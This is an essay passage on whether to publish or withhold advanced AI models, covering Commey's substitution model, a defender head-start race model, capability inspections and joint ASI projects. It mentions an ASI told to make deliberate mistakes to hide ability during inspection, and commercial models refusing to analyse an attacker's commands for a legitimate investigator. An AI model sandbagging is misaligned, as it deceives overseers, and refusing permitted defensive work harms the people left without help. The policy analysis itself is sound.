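Commey's model compares publishing an AI with keeping it secret, based on which of three groups of users would get a similar AI anyway. Sophisticated adversaries, such as hostile states, can steal an AI, distil it, build their own or wait for someone else to publish one. Defenders, such as software maintainers, may also find a substitute but often have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic criminals can do very little until an AI is public.

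Commey assumes that each of the first two groups has a constant chance of obtaining a substitute at any moment, at a rate of λ per year. The chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), which is also how much publication would increase its chance of having the AI by then. Commey's starting values are λ = 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, publication would add

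e^(−0.95) ≈ 39 percentage points for adversaries

e^(−0.70) ≈ 50 percentage points for defenders

For opportunistic criminals, it would add nearly 100. In this example, secrecy therefore delays these criminals most, and it delays defenders more than hostile states.

Commey then compares four policies by their total social benefit, counting misuse, defence, the wider advantages of access and the harm from being unable to recall a model. The table gives the results for the starting values (higher is better) and for 2,048 other combinations.

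| Policy | Result with the starting values | Combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Give defenders a head start, then publish with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% |
| Publish immediately with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Keep the model under the developer's control | −1.46 | 18% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

Commey chose the values for illustration, so the percentages are not probabilities. Keeping control is best in 8% of combinations when the ranges are narrower and in 32% when they are wider. The analyst also supplies the model's figure for the harm from an irreversible release, and for an ASI, people would mostly disagree about that figure.

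The model is more useful for showing how security affects the choice. Theft is one of the routes included in the adversaries' λ, so a developer that cannot keep hostile states out gains less by withholding its AI model. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes slowly, at a rate of 0.2, and defenders quickly, at 1.5. Publication then adds 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders. For adversaries, a well-guarded ASI that nobody else could reproduce would be closer to this case than today's models are, so publishing it would help a hostile state much more.

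### Letting defenders use it first

A developer can share the use of its model while keeping the weights, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model the benefits of this as a race between an attacker and a defender over a software flaw. The attacker must find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and release a fix, which users take about nine weeks to install. Each step has some chance of success each week, and a better AI raises that chance for everyone who has it.

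A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

and the defender, who needs one more week to send out the repair, about

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks

If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, it needs

1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 12 weeks

so the defender tends to finish first. In Landolt and colleagues' main case, the best policy is to give defenders the model 24 weeks before everyone else, which reduces attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. A head start remained the best choice in at least 80% of their simulations for each pair of successive models. The weekly chances are rough, however, since they come from a panel of five AI "experts" that estimated them from test results.

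The model assumes that attackers stay a generation behind until the public release. An attacker who stole the weights or got in through a partner's contractor, as a group of hobbyists did with Mythos Preview, would again need only seven weeks. Commey's formula for the chance that defenders are protected in time does allow for this:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Here μ is how quickly defenders put protection in place, λ is how quickly adversaries get a substitute, and T is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a 24-week head start works 58% of the time. If easier theft raised λ to 4, that figure would fall to 37%.

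The chosen partners would have little reason to steal a model they could already use. A rival outside the group might wait too if it believed the release date. If the model was worth $2 billion a year to that rival, getting it 24 weeks early would be worth about $920 million, less than the $1 billion cost of the spying operation in the earlier examples. But a hacker who wanted to attack before defenders finished their repairs would still want to steal the model, and every partner would be another possible way in.

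Even a rival with full access may want its own copy, because the developer can withdraw access or restrict what the model will do. Commey describes how the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attacker's commands, apparently because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own computers. A military would be even less willing to depend on an ASI that a foreign company could switch off.

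### Proving what it can do without revealing how

A developer could let outsiders test its ASI without showing them how it works. An inspector might bring problems that the developer had never seen, watch the ASI solve them on the developer's computers and report only the scores. Governments could then prepare for what the ASI could do, which Bostrom considered one of the main benefits of openness about capabilities. He also noted that this openness would show the developer's own government exactly when to take over the project.

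Such a test could prove that the ASI was at least as capable as its scores showed, but it could not rule out greater ability, because the developer could have told the ASI to make mistakes. The test would therefore be better at confirming rivals' fears than at calming them. It would give a rival that had dismissed the ASI as a rumour more reason to steal it, and a rival that already feared the worst would still have to wonder what the developer was hiding. Still, a credible inspector might prevent an attack on a harmless project.

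To rule out hidden abilities, inspectors would have to see more of the developer's work. The consultants of 1946 faced the same problem, and wrote that negotiators had to know enough to tell that nothing important was missing. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman call this the transparency–security trade-off, a term they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

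Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections to enforce a ban on building ASI. Rivals can already see the largest data centres from satellites, so inspecting them would reveal little, and countries could keep them separate from military computers. But checking a ban is easier than measuring an existing ASI, because inspectors can look for the computers without having to understand the model.

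### Building it together

A joint project would let rivals share control of the ASI as well as its benefits. Its members would have much less reason to steal, and without a race between them they could spend more time on safety. But a member might still want a secret copy in case the project collapsed or the others outvoted it, and countries outside the project would want the ASI as much as before.

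Each additional member would also be another source of leaks. If each of five members had an independent 5% chance per year of letting the weights escape, the yearly chance of at least one escape would be

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

The Manhattan Project took the same risk with its British scientists, who included the spy Klaus Fuchs.

The 1946 plan relied on delay to protect its members from one another. Baruch estimated that a country that illegally seized one of the Authority's plants might need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. With a shared ASI there would be no such delay, because a member that seized a data centre holding a complete copy could use it the same day. The members could store parts of the weights in different countries so that none could run the ASI alone, but this would make the ASI slower, and the country with most of the computers might still have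 the most power.

A joint project would be easiest to agree on before anyone had a clear lead. Once a developer had a secret ASI, it would have to give up its advantage, and its rivals would have to stop their own work before they could be sure it had done so.
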